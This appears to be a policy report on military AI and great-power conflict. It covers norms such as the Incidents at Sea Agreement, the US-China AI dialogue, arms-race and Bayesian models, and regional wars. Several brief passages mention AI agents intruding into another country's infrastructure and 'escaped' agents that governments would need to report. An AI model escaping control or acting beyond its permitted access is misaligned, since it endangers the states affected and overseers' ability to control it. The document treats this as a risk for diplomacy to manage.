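In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, commercial sites within reach of its weapons. The attacks show that a government at war will treat data centres as legitimate targets, which may make it easier to imagine hitting them in other circumstances. They are not an example of preventive war, because the war had already started and nothing public suggests that Iran was trying to stop the development of a more powerful AI.

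CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, examines how the arrival of AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes, a former White House official, has called on the US government to assess whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first if it made a surprise breakthrough. He also wants planners to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that bombing data centres because of how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness".

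Stokes also asked the intelligence agencies to work out what evidence they would need to justify an attack. Setting a demanding standard in advance would make a mistake like the one over Iraq less likely. But China's analysts will read the same proposals, and an American search for the location and purpose of Chinese data centres will look more threatening once such strikes are under discussion.

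### Why the superpowers might hold back

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. An air strike would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country for training a model, which looks harmless because it doesn't violate anyone's territory or kill anyone.

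The disbelief they describe is the least durable of these protections, because it lasts only until leaders see convincing evidence of rapid progress. Proposals like Stokes's show that some people close to government already take that possibility seriously. The fear of nuclear war should last longer because it does not depend on doubts about AI, though it could weaken if leaders came to believe that AI had made retaliation ineffective.

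Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself at an explosive rate. They also identify a less direct route to war through Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the tension over the island and could turn a crisis there into a war even if neither government decided to bomb the other's data centres.

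## What shared norms would change

A government that fears a surprise attack has to compare its rival's behaviour with what a peaceful state would do, and a shared norm changes that baseline. If navies expect each other to announce any large movement of autonomous submarines, a state with no hostile plans will announce the movement or postpone it. Unannounced movements then become rare, so any that still occur are stronger evidence of an attack.

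### How a norm changes the meaning of a signal

In the earlier submarine example, a state put the chance that its rival was preparing an attack at 30 per cent. The rival would disperse its submarines 80 per cent of the time if it was preparing an attack, and 30 per cent of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, an unexplained dispersal raised the state's estimate to 53 per cent, past the one-third threshold for striking first.

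Suppose a norm of announcing such movements cuts the peaceful rate from 30 to 5 per cent. An unexplained dispersal now raises the state's belief to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87

The state would still strike, because it is surer than before that an attack is coming. But a peaceful rival now sets off this false alarm 5 times in 100 instead of 30, so a mistaken attack is one-sixth as likely.

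The norm has the opposite effect on a state that trusts its rival. If the state starts with only a 5 per cent suspicion and there is no norm, an unexplained dispersal raises its belief to about 12 per cent, and it waits. With the norm, the same dispersal raises its belief to 46 per cent, which is past the threshold, so it would attack.

| Initial suspicion | Belief after a dispersal, no norm | Belief after a dispersal, with norm | Chance of striking a peaceful rival, no norm | Chance of striking a peaceful rival, with norm |
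|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 87% | 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 12% | 46% | 0% | 5% |

With these numbers, the norm makes war less likely overall if the state is suspicious on more than one occasion in six. If it is suspicious half the time, the average chance of a mistaken attack falls from 15 to 5 per cent. Rivals in an arms race are probably suspicious on more than one occasion in six, but two states on good terms might not be.

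### Why a breach needs a quick explanation

AI makes accidental breaches more likely, because a system can break a rule that its government meant to keep. A faulty update could send submarines to sea without the knowledge of the admirals who had promised to announce such movements. The more faithfully states had followed the norm until then, the more alarming this would look.

A prompt explanation can remove much of the suspicion that a fault causes. Suppose an innocent rival could give a convincing account of the fault 90 per cent of the time, while an attacker could fake one 30 per cent of the time. After hearing one, the trusting state would lower its estimate of the chance that its rival is an attacker from 46 to 22 per cent, and it would wait.

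The suspicious state's belief that its rival means to attack would fall only from 87 to 70 per cent. To bring it below one third, the explanation would have to be about 14 times as likely to come from an innocent rival as from an attacker. A telephone call could hardly provide such strong evidence, but turning the submarines around in plain view might, because an attacker would have to give up the attack to do it.

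A norm therefore needs a fast channel through which a state can explain a breach. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about its agents' intrusion in June. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either the Chinese or the American government has a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into its sensitive infrastructure is not a deliberate attack.

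Crisis communication also depends on both sides answering. China cancelled several regular military meetings with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Refusing to talk showed anger, but in a worse crisis the other side might take it as a sign that an attack was coming.

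### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. A captain on either side could have mistaken such an encounter for the start of an attack.

The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and signal their manoeuvres. They could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each navy had to give several days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from both met every year to review complaints. Neither side gave up any ships. According to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the agreement did not at first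 seem a prominent part of that year's arms control package.

American officials' rough estimates, the figures usually given, are more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year by the early 1980s. The agreement coincided with a general easing of tension, which could explain part of the fall. But relations were very bad again by 1983, and incidents should have increased again if the political mood had been the only cause. Nobody can say whether any of the incidents that did not happen would have led to war.

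The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations, but a rule that fails to stop an act can still help the victim interpret it. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The Soviets had warned by radio that they had orders to do so. Both sides understood what the collision was about, so neither mistook it for the start of a war.

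Later agreements have worked less well. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but CNAS notes that dangerous encounters continued. China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, and the United States wants to show that they may go there. A government that uses close passes to drive the other side away has little reason to make encounters safer.

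India and China offer a more encouraging example. When their troops fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, both sides mostly avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. The agreements did not prevent deadly fighting, but CNAS thinks avoiding firearms probably reduced the number of deaths. Because troops normally don't shoot in these border fights, any shooting would also be a clear sign that something had changed.

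### The record in cyberspace

States have had more trouble agreeing on what behavior is normal in computer networks. Many prefer not to say which attacks they would punish, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. An American intelligence official gave two reasons for it. If a government announces a red line, its rivals may feel free to do anything short of it, and if they cross the line, the government must respond or lose credibility.

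*Deterrence by Norms to Stop Interstate Cyber Attacks* (Taddeo, 2017) argues that this ambiguity makes escalation worse. The great majority of cyber attacks destroy nothing and kill nobody, and these attacks are cheap and usually succeed. If no state says where the limits are, every state keeps launching them and building better tools. Defence can't deter them, because every system has flaws that a determined attacker will eventually find. Taddeo would instead deter attackers with norms that make an attack so politically damaging to the attacker that it is no longer worth launching.

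In April 2017, the G7 countries signed a declaration endorsing voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or use hacking to steal intellectual property, and they should report software flaws so that companies can fix them. Soon afterward, the WannaCry attack spread to computers around the world using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and not disclosed. Taddeo points out that the United States faced no penalty, although it had signed the declaration.

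Taddeo concludes that the norms must become binding, and that an international authority, for which she proposes the UN Security Council, must be able to investigate attacks, name the culprits and punish them. But the United States, Russia and China, three of the states most often accused of cyberattacks, can each veto the Council's decisions and so could block any judgment against themselves. Her argument for clear limits is stronger than her choice of enforcer, because even without penalties, victims can use agreed limits to tell which intrusions are out of the ordinary.

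Shared norms work only if states mostly keep to them. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging each other's critical infrastructure. That December hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denies responsibility.

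The UN process recovered from its 2017 breakdown. Member states reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and in 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. But states still break into each other's infrastructure, and the norms have done little to reduce how often they do so without planning an attack. A victim can therefore infer little more from an intrusion than before about whether an attack is planned.

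The navies had some advantages that states lack in cyberspace. A captain could see which ship had cut in front of him, and a collision endangered both crews, whereas a hacker can hide and may harm only the victim. CNAS adds that the United States, China and Russia do not have clearly shared interests in cyberspace, and that states never settled basic definitions. These are bad signs for any norm about AI agents in computer networks. Norms for drones at sea or in the air should be easier to keep.

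### Rules for what machines do in public

Under CNAS's main proposal, states would agree on rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft act when they meet, warn each other before sending them into disputed areas, and set up a military hotline for incidents. The proposal focuses on behavior because other sailors can see how a navy's drone boats behave, but nobody outside that navy can read their code. Horowitz's "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" is similar.

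One possible rule is that an autonomous ship may fire only after someone has fired at it. A state could announce this rule on its own and advise others to adopt it. If every navy adopted the rule and every machine obeyed it, no machine would fire first unless its sensor data showed an attack that had not happened. Because of that risk, the navies would also need the hotline.

CNAS prefers rules that countries hurt themselves by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for instance, gives enemy soldiers a reason not to surrender. Other rules can collapse in wartime. Before the First World War, the law of the sea limited how a warship could attack merchant ships, but a submarine that surfaced to comply became an easy target. Germany eventually let its submarines sink ships without warning. A rule that made drones much less useful in battle would probably fail in the same way.

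States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Fighter pilots already tip their wings to show a rival the missiles underneath. The rival can see those missiles, but it can't verify a drone's software from a painted stripe. Crews have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew could easily misread a marking. CNAS warns that a marking sailors trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no marking.

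States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airline route. Breaches would be easy to see. But clashes are most likely in areas whose ownership is disputed, and a government may fear that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim. *Autonomy and International Stability*, a 2024 CNAS study of uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, observes that even hostile states agreed on rules for military encounters in earlier periods of tension and new weapons.

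States could help prevent accidents by explaining how they test military AI. Others could copy the best methods, and fewer systems would malfunction, but a rival's weapons would also work better. A government would have to decide whether it was more afraid of a rival's AI being reliable or unreliable. CNAS suggests that governments could share their general procedures and keep the technical details secret.

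For nuclear forces, CNAS considers an agreement that people must make every launch decision, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. Russia would find the ban hard to accept because of its Poseidon drone. Requiring human control could also add risk, because a state that fears losing its leaders and cannot retaliate automatically might be quicker to launch on a false warning.

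### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. There was no second round under President Biden, but that November he and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot see whether a state is keeping this promise, because it could automate part of its launch system without anyone abroad noticing. A ship's crew, by contrast, can see when another ship breaks a rule about where to point its guns. The statement is useful as a shared principle, but it does little to help either side interpret the other's behaviour in a crisis.

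The United States and China reached their next agreement in September 2026, when President Xi visited Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to continue talks on AI's risks and benefits, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, had begun during trade talks that month. The White House calls the AI talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but it uses that phrase for AI in general.

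Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it does not require either country to slow its development of AI, leaves the balance of power between them unchanged, and has no means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, the lack of limits on AI is not a failure. She also finds a shared worry to build on, since China listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers of military AI in a 2021 position paper.

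Bessent similarly said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents.

The two governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the earlier Straits Times report, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Who answers matters because the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in a statement republished by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Trade officials may be well placed to discuss a fault in a commercial model, but they would know much less about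 why a navy's drones had left port.

This arrangement could also expose the channel to trade disputes. The United States tightened its chip controls again days before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures, yet both sides still promised more cooperation on AI. That is mildly encouraging, although a military crisis would be far more serious than the chip dispute was.

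After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a broader understanding about military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Until the governments agree on what counts as a major military action, neither can tell when the other has broken the rule against autonomous AI.

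The second round of the AI dialogue was due by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether the round took place.

### Proposals for the dialogue

Chinese proposals for that round addressed the gaps in the September agreement. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes that the two countries first agree on what makes a risk serious and when a model is out of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so both sides had left the specifics for November.

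A deadline for reporting escaped AI agents would do the most to prevent a misreading. If both sides had promised to report an escape within, say, six hours, a government that discovered the other side's agent in its networks would know how long to wait before growing more suspicious. Without a deadline, it could not tell whether the other side was slow to report an escape or had sent the agent deliberately.

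Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests starting with risks that neither government creates on purpose. It considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising topic and proposes confidence-building measures for cyber incidents that involve AI. Both governments want to stop criminals from using AI to attack a power grid, so they should find it easier to cooperate on this. But cooperating against criminals would not help either government interpret the other's drones. It may help prevent war mainly by getting officials used to calling each other.

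The American think tank Brookings divides possible measures into two kinds. Governance measures make a crisis caused by military AI less likely, for example by banning certain uses. Preparedness measures limit the harm if one happens anyway. The submarine example suggests that states need both, because a rule that prevents most false alarms makes the remaining ones more dangerous.

The two sides also need a common vocabulary. Brookings (2025) describes unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts met 11 times in just over five years, across two US administrations. The experts found early on they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary together. In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author each propose steps towards agreement on acceptable uses.

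Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. They find that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. But China cancelled the maritime talks, among other meetings, in 2022, which shows that a permanent body cannot force a government to attend during a dispute, though it makes contact easier to resume afterwards.

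Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Rival governments could start by working through a few together. Each side would learn what the other would find alarming without having to reveal how its own systems work.

### Are unverified promises worth anything?

Critics can object that these norms are cheap talk, meaning statements that are equally easy to make whether or not they are true. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On this view, a state that secretly planned to automate its weapons would be as willing to make the promise as an honest one, so the promise is no evidence of which kind of state made it.

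This objection is strong where a state gains by secretly breaking its promise, but weaker where both sides want the same outcome and only need to know what the other will do. For example, rival navies both want to avoid accidental collisions, so a captain has good reason to believe the other navy when it says which way its ships will turn. An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is similar in one respect. CNAS expects most states to sign only if they already intend to keep that control, so a state that keeps its word loses little if another cheats.

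CNAS points out that a government's public commitment can also help its own officials argue for more testing or closer supervision when colleagues push for speed. The effect is probably small in a defence department whose leaders have ordered officials to eliminate "blockers". CNAS also warns that a government that openly violates its own principles damages its credibility and the norm.

### Could a norm help an attacker?

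An attacker might exploit a norm by behaving normally until the last moment. In the submarine example, suppose the attacker learns to prepare so quietly that an unexplained dispersal precedes an attack only 20 per cent of the time, down from 80. If the submarines stay in port, the suspicious state's belief that an attack is coming should fall only from 30 to 27 per cent. A state that did not know the attacker had learned to hide its preparations would lower its belief to 8 per cent and feel much safer than it was.

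A state can also announce a troop movement to disguise its purpose. Early in 2022, Russia said its troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise. In February, Ukraine used a European confidence-building agreement to ask Russia to explain its build-up near the border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded later that month. The agreement did not stop the invasion, but Russia's silence was a useful warning, since a state really holding an exercise would have had little reason not to answer.

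The danger is greater when a norm persuades honest states to disarm. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. CNAS thinks democracies are particularly at risk because their internal procedures make it harder for them to cheat. A rule about announcing submarine movements carries less risk, since a state can follow it and keep all its submarines.

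It makes sense to write norms about actions that an attacker can't easily avoid. Submarines have to leave port before they can surround an enemy's coast, so a rule about their movements lets an honest state distinguish itself from an attacker. A rule against suspicious-looking code would be much less useful, because an attacker could hide the code.

### Do norms need trust first?

Norms may follow from trust and do little to create it. If so, states would cooperate only when relations were already improving and the danger was low. China's agreement with the United States in September 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking fits this view. The security company FireEye found that successful Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American officials later said that China had broken its promise as relations worsened.

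The Cold War record is harder to explain this way. The superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* describes how they pursued both practical safeguards and trust-building diplomacy while deeply distrusting each other. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement about two weeks after the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which Soviet ships were using. The yearly naval meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

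Fear may explain some of the cooperation between rivals that people attribute to trust. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that rules for dangerous technologies, such as nuclear arms control, often emerge once people see how extreme the risk is. Both superpowers had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. The United States and China have not had a comparable scare over military AI, and the intrusions of 2026 were too minor to provide one. If rivals need shared fear to agree, the most useful norms may come only after a serious accident.

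## Why an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough

Even if the United States and China agreed on strict rules for military AI and kept them, they could not make promises for Russia, India or North Korea, and both would still have to plan for what those three might do. A race among many rivals is harder to stop than a race between two, and more pairs of governments can misread each other. A dispute between smaller states can also draw in the great powers.

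### More rivals in the race

Richardson's two-state model extends to any number of countries. Suppose n identical states each react to every rival's arsenal at a rate k, with a again standing for the burden of arms and g for a state's other reasons to arm. For each state:

dx/dt = k × (combined arms of the other n − 1 states) − a·x + g

If each of the n states holds x arms, fear of the others raises each state's arms by (n − 1)k·x and the burden lowers them by a·x. Each state's arms therefore grow without limit if (n − 1)k is greater than a, and level off at g / (a − (n − 1)k) if it is smaller.

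With k = 0.4, a = 1 and g = 1, two states settle at about 1.7 units of arms each, and three settle at 5 each. Four states keep adding arms without limit, even though each reacts no more strongly to any one rival.

Suppose a bilateral deal stops two of the four states from reacting to each other, but both keep reacting to the other two. With the same numbers as before, arms still grow without limit, but far more slowly. If one unit of time is a year, they eventually double about every 28 years instead of every three and a half. If the two states stopped reacting to anyone, their arms would level off at 1 unit each, and those of the other two at 3 units each. But the two states would then have to ignore a build-up by a third country, which neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to do.

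The model exaggerates the effect of adding states because in it every state fears every other. Britain does not arm against the United States, and allies may arm less because they can rely on one another. A state with many rivals may also have to divide its attention among them. If its reaction to each rival halves when the number of rivals doubles, adding rivals does not affect whether the race settles.

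Some rivalries are also mostly one-sided. Pakistan arms mainly against India, India partly against China, and China mainly against the United States. Suppose each country reacted only to the next one in that chain, adding 0.4 units of arms for every unit the other added. The effect of one extra American unit would then get smaller at each step, with 0.4 units added in China, 0.16 in India and 0.064 in Pakistan.

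India cited concerns of this kind in November 2026, when it opposed a UN resolution on regional arms control proposed by Pakistan and Belarus. A General Assembly committee approved it by 180 votes to 2, with only India and Israel against. According to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026), the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi objected to the assumption that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". He did not name China, but India could hardly accept a balance with Pakistan that left China out.

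### More pairs that can misread each other

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, four form six, and the nine nuclear-armed states form 36, although many of those pairs, such as Britain and France, are friendly. Suppose each of six rival pairs has a 1 per cent chance a year of a war that starts with a misreading. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such war is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 per cent a year. Over 20 years it is 70 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single pair.

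On these invented figures, a US-China agreement that removed all the risk between those two countries would lower the total annual risk only from 5.9 to 4.9 per cent. But this result depends heavily on assuming that every pair of countries is equally dangerous. If the risk were 3 per cent for the United States and China and 0.2 per cent for each of the other five pairs, the total would be about 4 per cent, and the same agreement would cut it to 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how the risk is distributed, although past wars have come disproportionately from a small number of long-standing rivalries.

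The risks are unlikely to be independent of each other either. A crisis over Taiwan would also put Japanese, South Korean and Russian forces on alert, so several governments might misread each other in the same week. If misreadings cluster, there will be more years without any war than the calculation suggests, but a war that does start is more likely to spread.

### How outsiders could draw the great powers in

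Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, asked whether other wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, could make a great-power war more likely. The first of their two models follows a small war as it grows:

great-power wars = number of small wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

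Kempkey and colleagues did not estimate the numbers, but a hypothetical example shows that the most important one is the share of dangerous confrontations that leaders manage to calm. Suppose there are 20 small wars in a decade, half of them draw in rival great powers, and one in ten of those produces a dangerous confrontation. If leaders calm 95 per cent of the confrontations, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.05 a decade. If AI reduced their success rate to 90 per cent, the expected number would double to 0.1.

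Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues credit good management. Leaders had hours to decide, they had learned over many crises how to communicate, and both governments could keep some distance from the forces they armed. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and officers resolved every one. Faster weapons and fabricated evidence could make such restraint harder, although AI might also improve warning systems and crisis communication.

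The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 2 per cent chance of becoming one, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that none did. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided such a war, but Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, after a war between the two Korean states had brought American forces close to China's border. Many political scientists count China as a great power from 1950, which would mean that a smaller war has already led to a great-power war between the two countries that now lead in AI.

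An alliance could have the same effect today. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. In 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said that if a wilful act killed a Filipino there, it would be very close to an act of war. If a faulty Chinese drone boat killed a sailor, the Philippines would have to decide whether the killing was wilful, and the United States would have to decide whether the treaty applied. A rule for encounters between US and Chinese drones would not cover this case.

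China could misjudge the American response too. Kempkey and colleagues cite older studies in which allies fought alongside each other in only 23 to 30 per cent of cases, counting all treaty obligations. A later study, which counted only the situations each treaty covered, put the figure at about 75 per cent. A government that relied on the lower figure might take risks it would avoid if it knew the higher one.

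An outsider might also carry out an attack and frame someone else for it. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, their code contained clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers worked out within weeks that the clues were false, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. In a military crisis, a government might not have weeks to identify the attacker. AI also makes it easier to fabricate evidence, including video of an atrocity or of a leader giving an order, although technical standards that record where an image came from could help expose some fakes.

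The second model concerns small wars that worsen relations between great powers without drawing them into the fighting. It multiplies the existing risk of a great-power war by an "instability effect", where 1 means that small wars make no difference. A value of 1.2 would raise a 5 per cent risk to 6 per cent. One source of instability is a country changing its patron. In 2023, for example, Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Armenia, which had relied on Russia for protection, turned towards the West.

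Another source is the use of small wars to test weapons. According to Kempkey and colleagues, one Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Lessons from the use of Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine have shaped systems that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

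That is good evidence that AI-enabled weapons spread through wars, but much weaker evidence that they make a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably helped defenders more than attackers. Testing weapons in public can even reduce misperception, because a foreign army that has watched a drone fail against jamming has less reason to think the drone unstoppable.

Kempkey and colleagues share much of this caution. They judge that small wars are "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of a great-power war directly. They also think small wars are likely to speed up competition over military AI, but call the resulting rise in the chance of war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Their ratings reflect how confident they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise. They use a British intelligence scale to attach numbers to words, but "somewhat likely" is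 not on that scale.

Some of the routes Kempkey and colleagues describe share a cause, the spread of AI, so adding the risks together could count the same trend twice. They assume in every case that smaller states and armed groups will obtain capable AI, and they don't estimate how likely the great powers are to go to war directly. Their study therefore gives good reasons to stop ignoring smaller wars, but it doesn't show that these wars are nearly as dangerous as direct rivalry.

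### India and Pakistan in 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. In the four days of fighting that followed, both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border, and India used AI to help find targets.

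China was involved at least as a supplier, since Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters. India's deputy army chief later said that China had also given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments, but Pakistan said it had not relied on such help. India and Pakistan already had opposing great-power patrons in their 1971 war, though Kempkey and colleagues describe such an alignment as new. India had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal to show support for Pakistan. The superpowers did not fight each other, so opposing patrons do not make a wider war inevitable.

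The most dangerous moment may have come on 10 May, when India struck the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated, but a government that expects to have less than a minute to judge an incoming missile has a strong reason to let software do it.

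The fighting stopped later that day. American officials had pressed both sides to end it, and senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed the terms by telephone. India insists that the United States did not mediate. Outside powers can therefore restrain a regional war as well as widen it, and a direct line between the two armies was useful however much the United States contributed.

India and Pakistan have also had the kind of accident that norms are meant to help countries explain to each other. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to say so publicly. Pakistan did not retaliate. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement left out cruise missiles. Relations were fairly quiet at the time, and the same missile would have looked much more like an attack during the fighting in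 May 2025.

In his essay on the AI arms race, Gill warned that regional competition could "throw up a few nasty deployment surprises". He was also concerned that if one nuclear-armed state uses AI to gain an advantage in the early, non-nuclear stages of a conflict, the other may threaten to use nuclear weapons sooner. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's, already refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

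India has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In October 2026 its delegate told the UN that India was ready to make this policy a legal commitment with other states, and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

A US-China agreement would affect the rivalry between India and Pakistan only if it covered what the US and China supply to their partners. China could decide not to supply Pakistan with certain autonomous weapons, for instance, but it would probably want the United States to accept similar limits on sales to India.

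### What states have agreed more widely

Governments have produced several broader statements on military AI since 2023. No statement in the table binds anyone legally.

| Measure | Support | Notable absences or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India and Pakistan did not join |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Organisers did not invite Russia |
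| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China did not endorse the text |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | About 35 of the 85 states that attended | The United States and China did not sign |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against |
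| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the opponents |

The Political Declaration calls on states to test military AI properly, subject it to legal review and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text does not. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The number of states endorsing its texts fell sharply in 2026, and the United States joined China in not endorsing them.

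The United States, which had launched the Political Declaration in 2023, moved in the same direction at the UN. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but joined Russia and North Korea in voting against a similar one in 2025. American diplomats said the new resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

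That resolution also set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. It was the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI and its effects on international security, as Klare reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The resolution did not call for states to negotiate rules.

On nuclear weapons, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among the opponents, but not China, India or Pakistan. A vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a state wants to automate a launch, because Britain, France and the United States also opposed it, and they had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control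 of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a rival that was already suspicious might still take such a vote as evidence.

These measures do little to prevent states from misreading each other's intentions, because they mostly concern actions that rivals can't see. But the votes show which governments might support more specific rules.

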